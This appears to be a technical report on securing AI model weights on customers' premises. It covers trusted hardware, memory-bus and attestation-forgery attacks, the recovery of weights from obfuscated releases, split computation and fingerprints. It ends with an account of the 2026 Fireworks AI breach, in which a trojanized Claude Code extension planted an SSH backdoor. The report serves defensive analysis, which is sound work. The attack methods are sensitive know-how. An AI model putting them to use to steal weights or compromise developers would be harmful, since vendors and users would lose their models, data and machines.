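Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate systemic risks, which come with the components, from introduced risks, which the builders of a particular system create. Systemic risks include flaws in the processor's isolation, faulty GPU firmware, tampering before delivery, a broken cipher and the theft of a key that signs attestation reports. The builder can't repair any of these alone, but it can install patches quickly. RAND recommends that developers at its highest security level employ experts to look for undiscovered flaws.

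A vendor can introduce risks by leaving a debugging mode switched on, writing too generous a key policy, or using one key for too many copies of the model. A less obvious mistake is to replace an image that has a security hole without withdrawing the old image's right to the key. An attacker can then start the old version, pass attestation without forging anything, and use the hole to read the weights. The risk is greater on a customer's premises, because the customer may have kept every image the vendor delivered.

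NVIDIA's acceptance tests mostly cover introduced risks. They check that altered images get no key, that debugging tools can't get in, and that retired keys stop working. A customer and a vendor can run them together with a test key before the real weights arrive. Passing them gives little assurance against systemic risks, because a report forged with a stolen signing key would also pass.

Encryption also has to stay secure for as long as the model is valuable. The host necessarily holds the encrypted weights, and it can keep them in case the key leaks or the cipher is broken years later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

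### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows a language model very little once the model has loaded. NVIDIA reports inference at up to 98% of unprotected speed. NVIDIA sells the hardware and is reporting its best result, so customers should expect somewhat less. Even at 98%, a customer would have to buy about two extra servers for every hundred to make up for the lost speed.

In independent measurements, reported in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) found that moving data between processor and GPU took up to 19.7 times as long with protection, and starting a program on the GPU took up to 5.31 times as long. Encryption ran at only 3.36 GB per second, so the illustrative 1 TB model would take about five minutes to load through one encrypted channel.

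These findings are compatible with NVIDIA's. Tinfoil explains that computation inside the GPU runs at essentially full speed, because the chip works on unencrypted data there. The delay comes from the bounce buffer, a staging area that encrypted data must pass through on its way in or out. A language model stays in the GPU's memory, so only prompts, answers and instructions need to pass through the buffer. The illustrative service with 1,000 users produces about 200 KB of answers a second, a tiny fraction of what the encryption can handle.

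The penalty becomes severe when the GPU has to keep fetching data from main memory. In the worst case Yang and colleagues measured, with the GPU loading data on demand, a program took more than 164,000 times as long to execute. A model should therefore fit entirely in GPU memory. The server on which NVIDIA validated the Fortanix version has eight GPUs with about 816 GB of memory in total, too little for the 1 TB model unless the vendor compresses it or spreads it over several servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the security of connections between accelerators, so a vendor that uses several servers has to secure those connections separately.

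### What the designs exclude

A host that owns the building is well placed to exploit nearly everything that NVIDIA's threat model excludes: physical attacks, side channels, denial of service, bad code in the protected area and a corrupt key-release administrator. Cohere also acknowledges physical attacks, side channels and loss of service as remaining risks in its own product.

Faulty code can expose the weights even on trusted hardware. The program that runs the model has to process whatever text users send, and it depends on large software libraries. If a specially written request can trigger a bug and take control of the program, the attacker can read the weights while the attestation report remains valid, because the image is the approved one. A host can try thousands of malformed requests on its own machine for as long as it likes, whereas an outsider who tries them on a vendor's online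 service risks discovery.

Side channels include timing, power use and patterns in encrypted memory. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from such patterns. The host supplies the electricity and controls everything else that runs on the machine, so it can take measurements that an ordinary cloud customer could not.

Denial of service does not reveal the weights, but each forced restart gives the host another chance to observe the system as it requests the key and loads the weights.

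### The attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on protected processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and gives access to the traffic between memory and processor.

This traffic consists of ciphertext, but the way server processors encrypt it is predictable. The encryption has the form

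*e* = *E*(*k*; *a*, *m*)

where *m* is the data, *a* is its address in memory, and *k* is the memory key. Nothing in the formula changes between one write and the next, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the traffic can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this predictability as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

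An earlier version of Intel's technology, for personal computers, avoided the problem by changing an input to the encryption at every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that manufacturers gave this up on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The servers therefore lack a safeguard that matters when the operator is hostile.

Battering RAM extracts secrets by making several addresses refer to the same place in memory. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), it evades the machine's start-up check for such duplicates. WireTap recovered the signing keys behind Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs. The researchers, quoted in the forum post *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, said that anyone with these keys could pass off an exposed machine as genuine protected hardware.

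TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5, the type of memory in recent servers. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues needed less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple tools. They recovered signing keys from Intel machines that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. This broke TDX, Intel's protection for whole virtual machines, as well as SGX. They also extracted secret keys from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX, on a Zen 5 processor.

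In 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed that an attacker may not need an interposer. The attack used only software to take over the security processor in AMD's EPYC Milan chips and read the secret from which each chip derives its signing keys. AMD's scheme ties each signing key to a firmware version, so anyone with the secret can sign reports that list newer firmware than the machine runs.

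| Attack | Hardware | Stated cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | "Low-cost" | Secrets in protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 | Similar to TEE.fail | Signing keys for SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Recent Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Signing keys for SGX and TDX, other secret keys on AMD |
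| Attack on EPYC Milan (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | The secret behind the chip's signing keys |

The cost for WireTap comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The post also gives a time of about 15 minutes for TEE.fail, which presumably excludes developing the attack. The evidence for the attacks themselves is stronger, since *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists the Battering RAM and TEE.fail papers in the proceedings of a leading security conference.

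### From a signing key to the weights

With any of these attacks, the host can steal the weights without reading a terabyte of them from memory. It can use a stolen signing key to forge a report that the vendor's approved image is running on a secure machine. A key service that accepts the report will send the model key to an ordinary computer, where the host can decrypt the weights and copy them.

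Chuang and colleagues ran a language-model application with no protection while it passed NVIDIA's attestation, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. This is the crucial step in stealing a model, though they did not steal a commercial one. They didn't have to break NVIDIA's GPU because, as Intel explains, its protection relies on the processor's protected area to establish that the GPU is trustworthy and to manage the data that passes between them.

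*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes tying the processor and GPU reports together by having the verifier approve both parts as a single unit or reject both. This would stop a host from combining genuine reports from different machines. It would probably help less if the host had a stolen processor key, because the host could then forge the processor's signature on the evidence that the two parts belong together.

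The vendor could also accept reports only from processors on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, along with checks that the machine is in a secure cloud facility, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops the idea of proving a machine's location. These measures are valuable against a stranger with a stolen key, but they can't protect a model on a customer's premises from the customer, because the approved processor is in the customer's own server room.

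Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key, and NVIDIA's verifier rejects revoked certificates. But someone has to notice the theft first, and a host that opens its own server to steal the key has no reason to report it.

The processors in NVIDIA's architecture are also affected. The architecture supports AMD's Milan chips and the fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon chips that Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. NVIDIA validated the Fortanix version on a server with AMD Zen 5 processors, a generation that Chuang and colleagues attacked.

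### How the manufacturers replied

AMD and Intel didn't dispute that the attacks work. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because its product was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope. After the two earlier attacks, Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability, and suggested that an optional integrity mode could add protection.

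A software update can't solve the underlying problem. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not make the necessary change to memory encryption on existing processors, so a full fix requires new chips. The researchers expect attacks of this type to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where the operator provides physical security and, as *TEE Anchor* notes, machines are harder to attack physically. It doesn't help a vendor whose model runs on the customer's premises.

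The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims to make attacks by a machine's owner economically or logically not worthwhile. Stealing a frontier model's weights could still be worthwhile, because even an attack that took a skilled team a year would cost far less than training the model. AMD's and Intel's products also fall short of RAND's conditions for its two highest security levels, which require protection against physical attacks that both companies say their products don't offer.

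Trusted hardware is still worth using on a customer's premises. It stops an administrator from simply copying the files and makes a stolen disk useless. A company that wanted the weights would have to plan the theft, find people able to carry it out and trust them to keep quiet. This may deter a bank that has a valuable contract with the vendor, but it is much less likely to deter a state with its own hardware laboratory.

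### A machine that its owner cannot inspect

The measures that protect the vendor also limit what the customer can see on its own machines. In NVIDIA's design, the vendor builds and hardens the image, which has remote login disabled, and the system blocks the customer's debugging tools and memory dumps. The customer's staff can see processor load, response times and error messages, but they can't look inside the running software.

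This makes ordinary security work difficult. If an intruder got into the virtual machine through a bug, the customer's monitoring tools couldn't read its memory. The customer also couldn't easily tell whether the vendor's software was recording their prompts. NVIDIA turns payload logging off by default, but its threat model doesn't cover the risk to the customer of a malicious image from the vendor.

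The customer does control the network, so it can restrict the virtual machine to approved addresses and measure how much the machine sends, though it can't read the encrypted traffic. Volume is a poor guide to whether the customer's documents are leaking, because text takes up so little space. The vendor's weights take up a terabyte, but one megabyte can hold about 160,000 words of the customer's documents. A limit that would delay the theft of the model for months could let a year of confidential correspondence through in an afternoon. Keeping the key service in the building and blocking all other outside connections would protect the customer better.

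Attestation can assure the customer that the image is the same one it approved last month, but not that the image is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that everyone involved should be able to examine the source code. They recommend a general-purpose program that loads any model and contains no secrets, so that it could be published with little harm to the vendor. NVIDIA instead promises vendors exclusive control of their source code. It says the parties can usually reach agreement without unrestricted access to the code, though it allows for source review and outside audits in sensitive deployments.

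The customer also needs evidence that the running program came from the code it examined, because whoever compiles a program can add something to it. A reproducible build provides this evidence because compiling the same code always produces the same file. The vendor and the customer each compile the published code, compare hashes and check that the attestation report contains that hash. Cohere uses this method and publishes the code for its protected service.

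Some components, including some of the firmware beneath Cohere's code, are closed to both sides. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how NVIDIA's GPU protection works from scattered documents and experiments, because NVIDIA has published no full specification. Even a complete audit of the software would not show whether the vendor had trained hidden behaviour into the weights.

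### Secure weight modules and tamper response

A more ambitious solution is to build hardware that resists attacks by its owner. The secure weight module on Gekker and colleagues' priority list would do this, but they describe it only briefly, and it is a research goal rather than a product a vendor could order.

Such a module would presumably hold the weights, the accelerator and the memory inside one physical barrier. Its connections would carry only prompts in and answers out. The host could not use an interposer without getting through the barrier to the memory slots.

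Hardware with tamper response can also erase its secrets when it detects an attack. Banks already use small hardware security modules of this kind to protect payment keys. In a typical design, a fine mesh of conductors surrounds the circuit board. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes an electrical signal, which triggers a battery-powered circuit to erase the keys. The highest level of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, requires a device to detect and respond to physical intrusion.

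The same principle would work for model weights, because the vendor keeps the original and loses nothing if a copy is erased. The module would erase the model key, leaving only ciphertext on the disk. It would also have to clear the GPU's memory, since memory chips can retain data briefly after the power fails, especially when cold. A GPU that can write a terabyte a second could overwrite 96 GB in about a tenth of a second if a backup power supply kept it running.

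Size and heat are the main obstacles. A payment module can be a single card, whereas a server with eight GPUs is much larger and gives off several kilowatts of heat. Air or coolant has to pass through the barrier, and every opening is a possible way in. Maintenance is also awkward, because a technician couldn't replace a faulty memory module without setting off the alarm. When one part fails, the vendor might have to replace the entire server or send its own staff to open it.

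A knock during a move or a failing battery could set off a false alarm and erase the key. A customer that depends on the model would then lose service until the vendor supplied a new key. A less sensitive alarm would cause fewer of these interruptions but would be easier to defeat.

A determined host could also buy several modules and practise opening them. A state, and perhaps a large company, could afford to destroy five to learn how to open the sixth if the weights were valuable enough. The vendor could make this harder by numbering the modules, limiting how many each customer receives and refusing to supply more keys after an unexplained alarm.

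## Can software protections or split computation replace trusted hardware?

Software alone can't keep a model's weights secret from someone who controls the machine running it, because the machine has to read the weights to compute with them. Splitting the computation can keep most of the weights off the host's machines, but the design described below still needs trusted hardware and stops working when the connection to the vendor fails. Vendors may still want these methods because they run on servers that are already on sale, while no tamper-responding module for a whole model is.

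### Encrypted model files

Developers often distribute weights in a file format called Safetensors. The file's header lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a table of weights), and its body contains the numbers. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption to this format. It encrypts each tensor with its own random key and then encrypts those keys with a master key. The header stays readable so that existing programs can find each tensor, and a digital signature exposes any change to the header.

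When a program opens the file, the loader checks the signature and requests the master key, typically from a key service. The header contains the vendor's conditions for releasing the key, such as a particular device or a valid attestation report. If the service accepts the request, the loader decrypts each tensor the first time the program uses it and keeps the decrypted copy in memory.

The format works well against the assumed attacker, who has the whole file and any tools they like but no key. A vendor could even publish the encrypted file, and anyone who copied it would learn only the header's contents, which include the tensors' names and shapes. Zhu and colleagues assume the key service is trustworthy and leave its protection out of scope.

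Encryption mainly slows loading. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took 27 seconds to load in the serving program vLLM when encrypted, compared with 1.7 seconds when unencrypted. Across six models, loading took between 6 and 20 times as long. The paper gives an average of about 8 times, but its measurements average 13. Once loaded, the models generated text at speeds within 3% of normal. Most of the delay came from copying data between buffers, so better code could reduce it.

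Encryption protects the weights only until the loader decrypts them. An administrator can then save the contents of memory, or change the loader to write the decrypted tensors to disk. If the vendor's condition for releasing the key is a device number, the altered loader can send the expected number. Requiring an attestation report lets the key service detect the altered loader, but only because trusted hardware signs the report.

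The format also lets a vendor encrypt only some of the tensors, which saves time. This could suit a company that has fine-tuned a few tensors of an open model, since the others are public. If the whole model is secret, the host would get every tensor the vendor left unencrypted and might be able to train replacements for the rest.

### Shuffling the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, developed by Jain and colleagues, removes the predictable order in which serving programs store the weights in GPU memory. It loads the layers in random order, scatters each tensor across separate 2 MB pages, and can reshuffle the pages while the model runs. The model's answers don't change because the GPU's page map, which translates the addresses that programs use into physical locations, tracks where the pages are. CloakLM also sends dummy traffic over the PCIe bus, which leaves a thief less capacity for copying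 data.

To test CloakLM's page shuffling, Jain and colleagues dumped the GPU's memory, joined neighbouring pages into segments and tried different orders until the rebuilt model gave a known correct answer. They recovered up to 11 GB of weights, equal to 16 layers of a Llama model, in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

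The evidence on bus attacks is weaker because the researchers had no device for recording bus traffic and simulated it instead. Their target was also a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. CloakLM's shuffling reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Each shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and answers didn't slow measurably when shuffles were at least 1,500 processing steps apart. The dummy traffic adds about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, or 18 minutes for the illustrative 1 TB model. It increases the time to copy 48 GB over the bus from 45 seconds to just over 8 minutes. At that rate, a thief could still copy 1 TB in about three hours.

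CloakLM assumes that the attacker does not control the serving machine's software, such as another customer in the same data centre or a technician with a probe. It trusts the operating system, the hypervisor and the drivers, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who controls these can defeat it. On a customer's premises, the customer's administrator can look up the page map. GPUs also commonly store the map in their own memory, so a complete dump of that memory might include it.

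A thief without the map may not need to try every page order. Pages from the same tensor probably have similar statistics, which would help the thief group them, and the thief could test one layer at a time. CloakLM would be most useful inside a protected virtual machine, where the hardware keeps out the administrator and the shuffling makes physically probing the GPU's memory less rewarding.

### Releasing altered weights

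A vendor could also transform the weights before delivery so that the host can run the altered model but can't recover the original weights. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing schemes of this kind make only informal security claims, and it proposes exact definitions.

Let *W* be the original weights and *k* a secret key, which some schemes don't need. The vendor produces the altered weights *W*′:

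*W*′ = Release(*k*, *W*)

The scheme is correct if *W*′ gives nearly the same answer as *W* to any prompt *x*. Its security is defined by how well an attacker can do in a set of games, as is standard in cryptography.

| Game | What the attacker receives | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | *W*′ | By producing weights very close to *W* |
| Efficient inference | *W*′ and a prompt *x* | By getting the answer that *W*′ gives, with less computation than running *W*′ |
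| Indistinguishability | *W*′ and two different sets of original weights, *W*₀ and *W*₁, trained on the same data | By working out which set the vendor altered to make *W*′ |

A scheme is secure in the first two games if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. It is secure in the indistinguishability game if no such attacker can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The efficient-inference game matters because some schemes make the altered model slow so that customers have to pay for full speed. An attacker who recovers *W* can run it at full speed and compare it with *W*₀ and *W*₁, so a scheme that is insecure in the weight-recovery game is also insecure in the other two.

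Security against weight recovery is a low standard, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because a thief may be satisfied with different weights that work equally well. Indistinguishability may be too strict for any useful scheme to meet. An attacker can give the same prompt to *W*₀, *W*₁ and *W*′ and see which original *W*′ matches. This works because two separately trained models usually give measurably different outputs, and a correct scheme has to closely reproduce the outputs of the model it protects.

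None of the games rules out distillation. The efficient-inference game limits the attacker to less computation than a single run of *W*′, so it doesn't cover a host that spends weeks training a student model on the altered model's answers.

Yang and colleagues then broke TaylorMLP, a scheme published in 2024. It alters a model's MLP layers, the blocks of computation that follow each attention step. In these blocks, a weight *w* multiplies *f*(*z* + *b*), where *z* is an input, *b* is another learned number and *f* is a fixed, publicly known function. TaylorMLP hides *w* and *b*. It instead releases a reference point *z*₀ and the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum that approximates the function near that point. For *n* of 1 or more, the coefficients are

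*cₙ* = *w f*⁽ⁿ⁾(*s*) / *n*!

where *s* = *z*₀ + *b* and *f*⁽ⁿ⁾ is the *n*th derivative of *f*. The host can compute answers from these coefficients, but each one combines *w* with the unknown *s*.

Dividing one coefficient by another cancels *w*:

*c*₁ / (2*c*₂) = *f*′(*s*) / *f*″(*s*)

The host knows the function *f* and everything on the left, so it can solve for *s* numerically and then compute the original weight as *w* = *c*₁ / *f*′(*s*).

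The attack recovered more than 99.7% of the weights TaylorMLP had altered in each of six models, counting a weight as recovered if it was within 1% of its true value. For the largest model, Llama 2 13B, the attack took less than ten minutes on an ordinary 20-core processor. Renting a similar machine for that long would cost 22 cents. TaylorMLP had altered only 2.8 billion of that model's 13 billion parameters.

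TaylorMLP's failure doesn't prove that every such scheme will fail. But a vendor can't recall altered weights after delivery, and a host that keeps the file can use any attack that researchers publish later. Yang and colleagues recommend that designers try to break their schemes before release and prove them secure on the basis of well-studied mathematical problems. TaylorMLP's designers offered no such proof.

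### Splitting the computation

The vendor can also keep the weights on its own machines and leave the rest of the work to the customer's side. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system, called Talaria. The provider's GPUs perform the multiplications that involve the large tables of weights. The remaining steps run in a protected virtual machine that the customer controls, hosted in the provider's cloud. The main purpose is to hide prompts and answers from the provider. The design assumes that both sides follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the data they receive.

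Before the first request, the customer uses attestation to check the virtual machine. The virtual machine creates a table of random numbers, *P*, and sends it to the vendor. The vendor multiplies *P* by a table of weights, *W*, and returns the product *PW*, which the virtual machine stores.

Suppose a hospital employee then asks for a summary of a patient's notes:

1. The employee's computer sends the encrypted prompt to the virtual machine, which decrypts it and converts it into a table of numbers, *E*.
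2. The virtual machine creates a new secret table, *S*, and sends *E* + *SP* to the vendor. The added *SP* is a mask that hides *E*.
3. The vendor's GPU multiplies this by *W* and returns *EW* + *SPW*.
4. The virtual machine multiplies *S* by the stored *PW* and subtracts the result, leaving *EW*.
5. The virtual machine carries out the steps that don't need the large tables, such as the comparisons between words in attention, and goes back to step 2 for the next table of weights.
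6. After the last layer, the virtual machine chooses a token and starts on the next one. When the answer is complete, it encrypts the answer and sends it to the employee.

The vendor receives only masked numbers, though it can presumably tell how long the prompt is. The employee sees the prompt and the answer. The virtual machine has *P* and *PW*, but these don't determine *W*, because *P* has fewer rows than *W*, so infinitely many tables would give the same *PW*.

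However, the virtual machine also handles *E* and *EW* in readable form. A customer who could read both could solve a set of linear equations for *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows, they would need about 4,096 independent rows of *E*. Each token supplies one row, so roughly 3,000 words of text might be enough. Huang and colleagues recognise this danger and rely on attestation and isolation to keep the customer from looking inside the virtual machine.

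Talaria therefore still depends on trusted hardware, and its threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels. Its test system used AMD's SEV-SNP, from which Chuang and colleagues extracted secret keys. A customer hosting the virtual machine could attack it to get the weights, and a provider hosting it could do so to get the prompts.

The mask also appears to have a mathematical weakness. The vendor knows *P*, and because *P* has fewer rows than columns, the vendor can find a list of numbers *v*, not all zero, for which *Pv* = 0. Multiplying the masked table by *v* removes the mask:

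(*E* + *SP*)*v* = *Ev*

This gives the vendor exact information about *E*. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues warn against masks that leave such gaps, but their main protocol seems to use one. Adding rows to *P* until it is square would normally close the gap, but the virtual machine could then calculate *W* from *P* and *PW*.

In tests, Talaria cut the share of prompt tokens that an attacker could reconstruct from over 97% to about 1%. The three attacks used trained models or optimisation to guess the text, and none seems to exploit this gap. Talaria's answers were identical to the unprotected model's. It also responded faster than two other secure designs as the number of customers rose from 1 to 32. However, all the tests ran on a single cloud server, so they did not measure the delay that a long-distance connection would add.

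That delay could be severe. A model with 32 layers needs about four exchanges per layer, or about 128 for every token. If the vendor's GPUs were 2,000 kilometres away and each round trip took 20 milliseconds, each token would take more than 2.5 seconds and a 100-token answer more than four minutes. The GPUs would therefore have to be close to the virtual machine, but putting them in the customer's building would put the weights back on the host's premises.

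An air-gapped customer couldn't use a remote vendor, and any customer would lose the service if the vendor switched it off. The vendor gains little security over an ordinary online service, where the weights also stay on its own servers. The customer benefits because its prompts stay private, provided that neither the mask nor the virtual machine is broken.

### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption keeps data secret without trusted hardware. A server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the decrypted result is close to what the same calculation would give on unencrypted numbers. The secrecy depends on a hard mathematical problem, so opening the server doesn't help a thief read the data.

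Running a large language model on encrypted data is still far too slow for most uses. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B took 94.5 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, and 25.3 seconds on eight. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100. Without encryption, Zhu and colleagues measured about 0.05 seconds to the first token for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. The faster encrypted system is therefore roughly 1,900 times slower on one GPU, but this is only a rough estimate because the models and test conditions differ.

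Part of the overhead comes from functions such as division and exponentials, which the encryption can't compute directly and has to approximate with polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, and restoring that capacity is slow.

Both systems encrypt the prompt, not the weights. The server in Fan and colleagues' design holds the weights in readable form, which suits a customer using a vendor's server but not a vendor whose model runs on a host's server. If the weights were encrypted instead, a standard scheme would produce answers encrypted under the same key. A host with that key could decrypt the weights. If only the vendor had the key, the host would have to send every answer to the vendor for decryption, which would require a connection and reveal the answers to the vendor.

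Secure multi-party computation can hide both the prompt and the weights by splitting the calculation between parties so that none of them sees all the data. But the parties have to exchange large amounts of data throughout the calculation, according to Fan and colleagues.

### What a fingerprint can prove after a theft

A fingerprint is a hidden feature that lets a vendor recognise its own model. It can be a mark in the weights, like those that Brown and colleagues tested, or an unusual answer that the vendor trains the model to give to a secret prompt. If the vendor suspects that a company is selling a stolen copy, it can open an ordinary account and try the secret prompts. If an unrelated model had an independent 1% chance of giving the expected answer to each prompt, the chance of it matching on all of five prompts would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

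Such a match is strong evidence that the suspect model came from the vendor's. A mark unique to each host can show which copy leaked, but not who took it, because the host's managers, a dishonest technician and an outside intruder could all have taken the same files. The vendor would also need to show that it had recorded the secret prompts before the dispute. Otherwise, it could have searched the suspect model for odd answers and called them fingerprints.

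A thief can try to remove the evidence. Yang and colleagues note that existing fingerprints survive ordinary fine-tuning but offer no strong guarantee against an attacker who targets the fingerprint specifically. If the vendor revealed the secret prompts in court, anyone else with a copy would also learn what to remove. The vendor can detect a mark in the weights without secret prompts, but only by examining the suspect's files, which may take a court order.

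A fingerprint doesn't stop anyone from copying or running the model, and Zhu and colleagues make the same point about watermarks. If a host runs a second copy on its own closed network, the vendor can't look for the fingerprint because it can't send prompts to the copy or inspect its files.

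## How does a break-in at one partner reach the other?

An intruder who breaks into one company can use credentials issued by its partner to enter the partner's systems. The partner's defences may all work as designed and still let the intruder in, because they check whether a credential is valid, not who is using it. In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, and three of its customers lost data: Uber, the software company Notion, and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools.

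### Why a valid credential is enough

Programs log in to each other with secrets such as API keys, long strings that identify an account. The partner's program must be able to log in at any hour without someone typing the key, so the partner stores the key on a machine, often in an environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts. Anyone who takes over the machine can read the key.

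In a common design, the program proves that it has the key *k* by attaching a code *s* to each request *q*:

*s* = MAC(*k*; *q*, *t*)

MAC is a published formula that mixes the key *k* with the request and the time *t*. The receiving server has its own copy of *k*, repeats the calculation and accepts the request if the results match. A thief with a copy of *k* gets the same result, so the server logs the thief's request as an ordinary one from the partner.

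Stolen keys to AI services are easy to sell. Buyers use them to run models at the victim's expense, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant found one resale service offering unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). A thief who supplied that service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

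Companies that host AI software are good targets because they store many customers' keys in one place. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 such platforms that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no vulnerability common to all of them and too little evidence to blame a single group.

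### The Fireworks AI incident

More than 10,000 companies use Fireworks, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, the security engineer David (2026) summarises the two bulletins the company then published. In the October bulletin, Fireworks said the intruder had reached environment variables for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These included API keys and tokens that customers had stored. At that time, Fireworks had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or traffic.

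By 9 November, the company knew that the intruder had also obtained billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks also disclosed another intrusion, which began with a security incident on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted its research machines. The next day, the attacker used that incident to reach the machines and run a program there, which exposed more customer data. UNN, relaying Bloomberg, put the number of files at tens of thousands.

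The AI supplier was working inside Uber's infrastructure. Uber had set up a cloud storage environment "specifically to enable the service provider's work", according to the legal filing quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. On 7 October, the intruder used the supplier's credentials to copy images of driving licences and the names, addresses, birth dates and licence numbers extracted from them. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection immediately. ITPro counted at least 16,236 affected drivers from state filings that were still incomplete, while Inc. Russia reports nearly 150,000.

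Uber had switched on alerts for this environment, which its own cloud security team oversaw. According to the filing, no alert fired because the intruder used valid credentials and data flows that the compromise at the supplier had opened up. Fireworks' job was to read driving licences, so a request for licences under its name was normal. The credentials gave no access to Uber's other systems. Hindustan Times' *Uber confirms hackers stole US drivers' personal information in third-party breach* places the records in Uber's account with Fireworks instead, but the filing is the better source.

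The intruder got further at Cursor, because the data taken from Cursor contained more credentials. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* summarise the company's report, which allows a reconstruction:

1. The intruder took a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy a storage bucket, an online folder through which Cursor shared data with Fireworks. The key only allowed reading.
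2. The bucket held agent traces, which are records of coding sessions between users and Cursor's AI agent. Most were from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode. Some contained working credentials that nobody had removed.
3. Those credentials opened online tools that Cursor's staff used. The intruder copied archived code, usage figures, some support data and credentials that customers had sent to the support team.
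4. Cursor detected the activity, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. But the intruder already had a credential that could publish to Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions.
5. On 29 October, the intruder used that credential to put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace's cache, where they stayed for about 11 hours.

A trace can easily include a password. If an agent opens a settings file that contains one or runs a command that prints one, the trace may record it. These traces contained keys to Cursor's internal tools, so some of the traces presumably came from Cursor's own engineers.

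At most 5,000 users received the tampered extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports on an examination of it by the macOS security firm Phorion. The extension added the attacker's key to the list of those allowed to log in to the user's machine and opened a tunnel back to the attacker's server. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like secrets, which would have shown the attacker which developers' machines to enter next. The login would have failed on most Mac and Windows machines because turning on remote access requires administrator rights.

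Notion's files were already on Fireworks' systems, so the intruder didn't need a Notion credential. Notion used Fireworks to classify AI chats for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* gives the dates. Fireworks reported the intrusion on the evening of 2 November, and Notion at first believed it had lost only synthetic test data. The next morning, Notion cut the connection and deleted its files at Fireworks. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real records might be involved, and by 8 November the companies had confirmed that the intruder had transcripts of real chats. The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of workspaces.

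The three customers all trace their losses to Fireworks, but their statements leave gaps that press accounts sometimes fill with guesses.

| Question | What the companies have confirmed | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| How did the intruder get Fireworks' credentials? | Fireworks found someone misusing them on 6 October | Fireworks has not explained the original theft |
| Which intrusion exposed which customer? | Uber lost its data on 7 October, before the intrusion through the cloud company | Notion's late notice suggests that it lost its data on 24 October |
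| Did one group do all of it? | Fireworks links the activity to a financially motivated group that sells AI access | No company has confirmed a single intrusion behind all three losses |
| Where did the marketplace credential come from? | Cursor says it was a stolen internal credential | The intruder probably found it in the staff tools |

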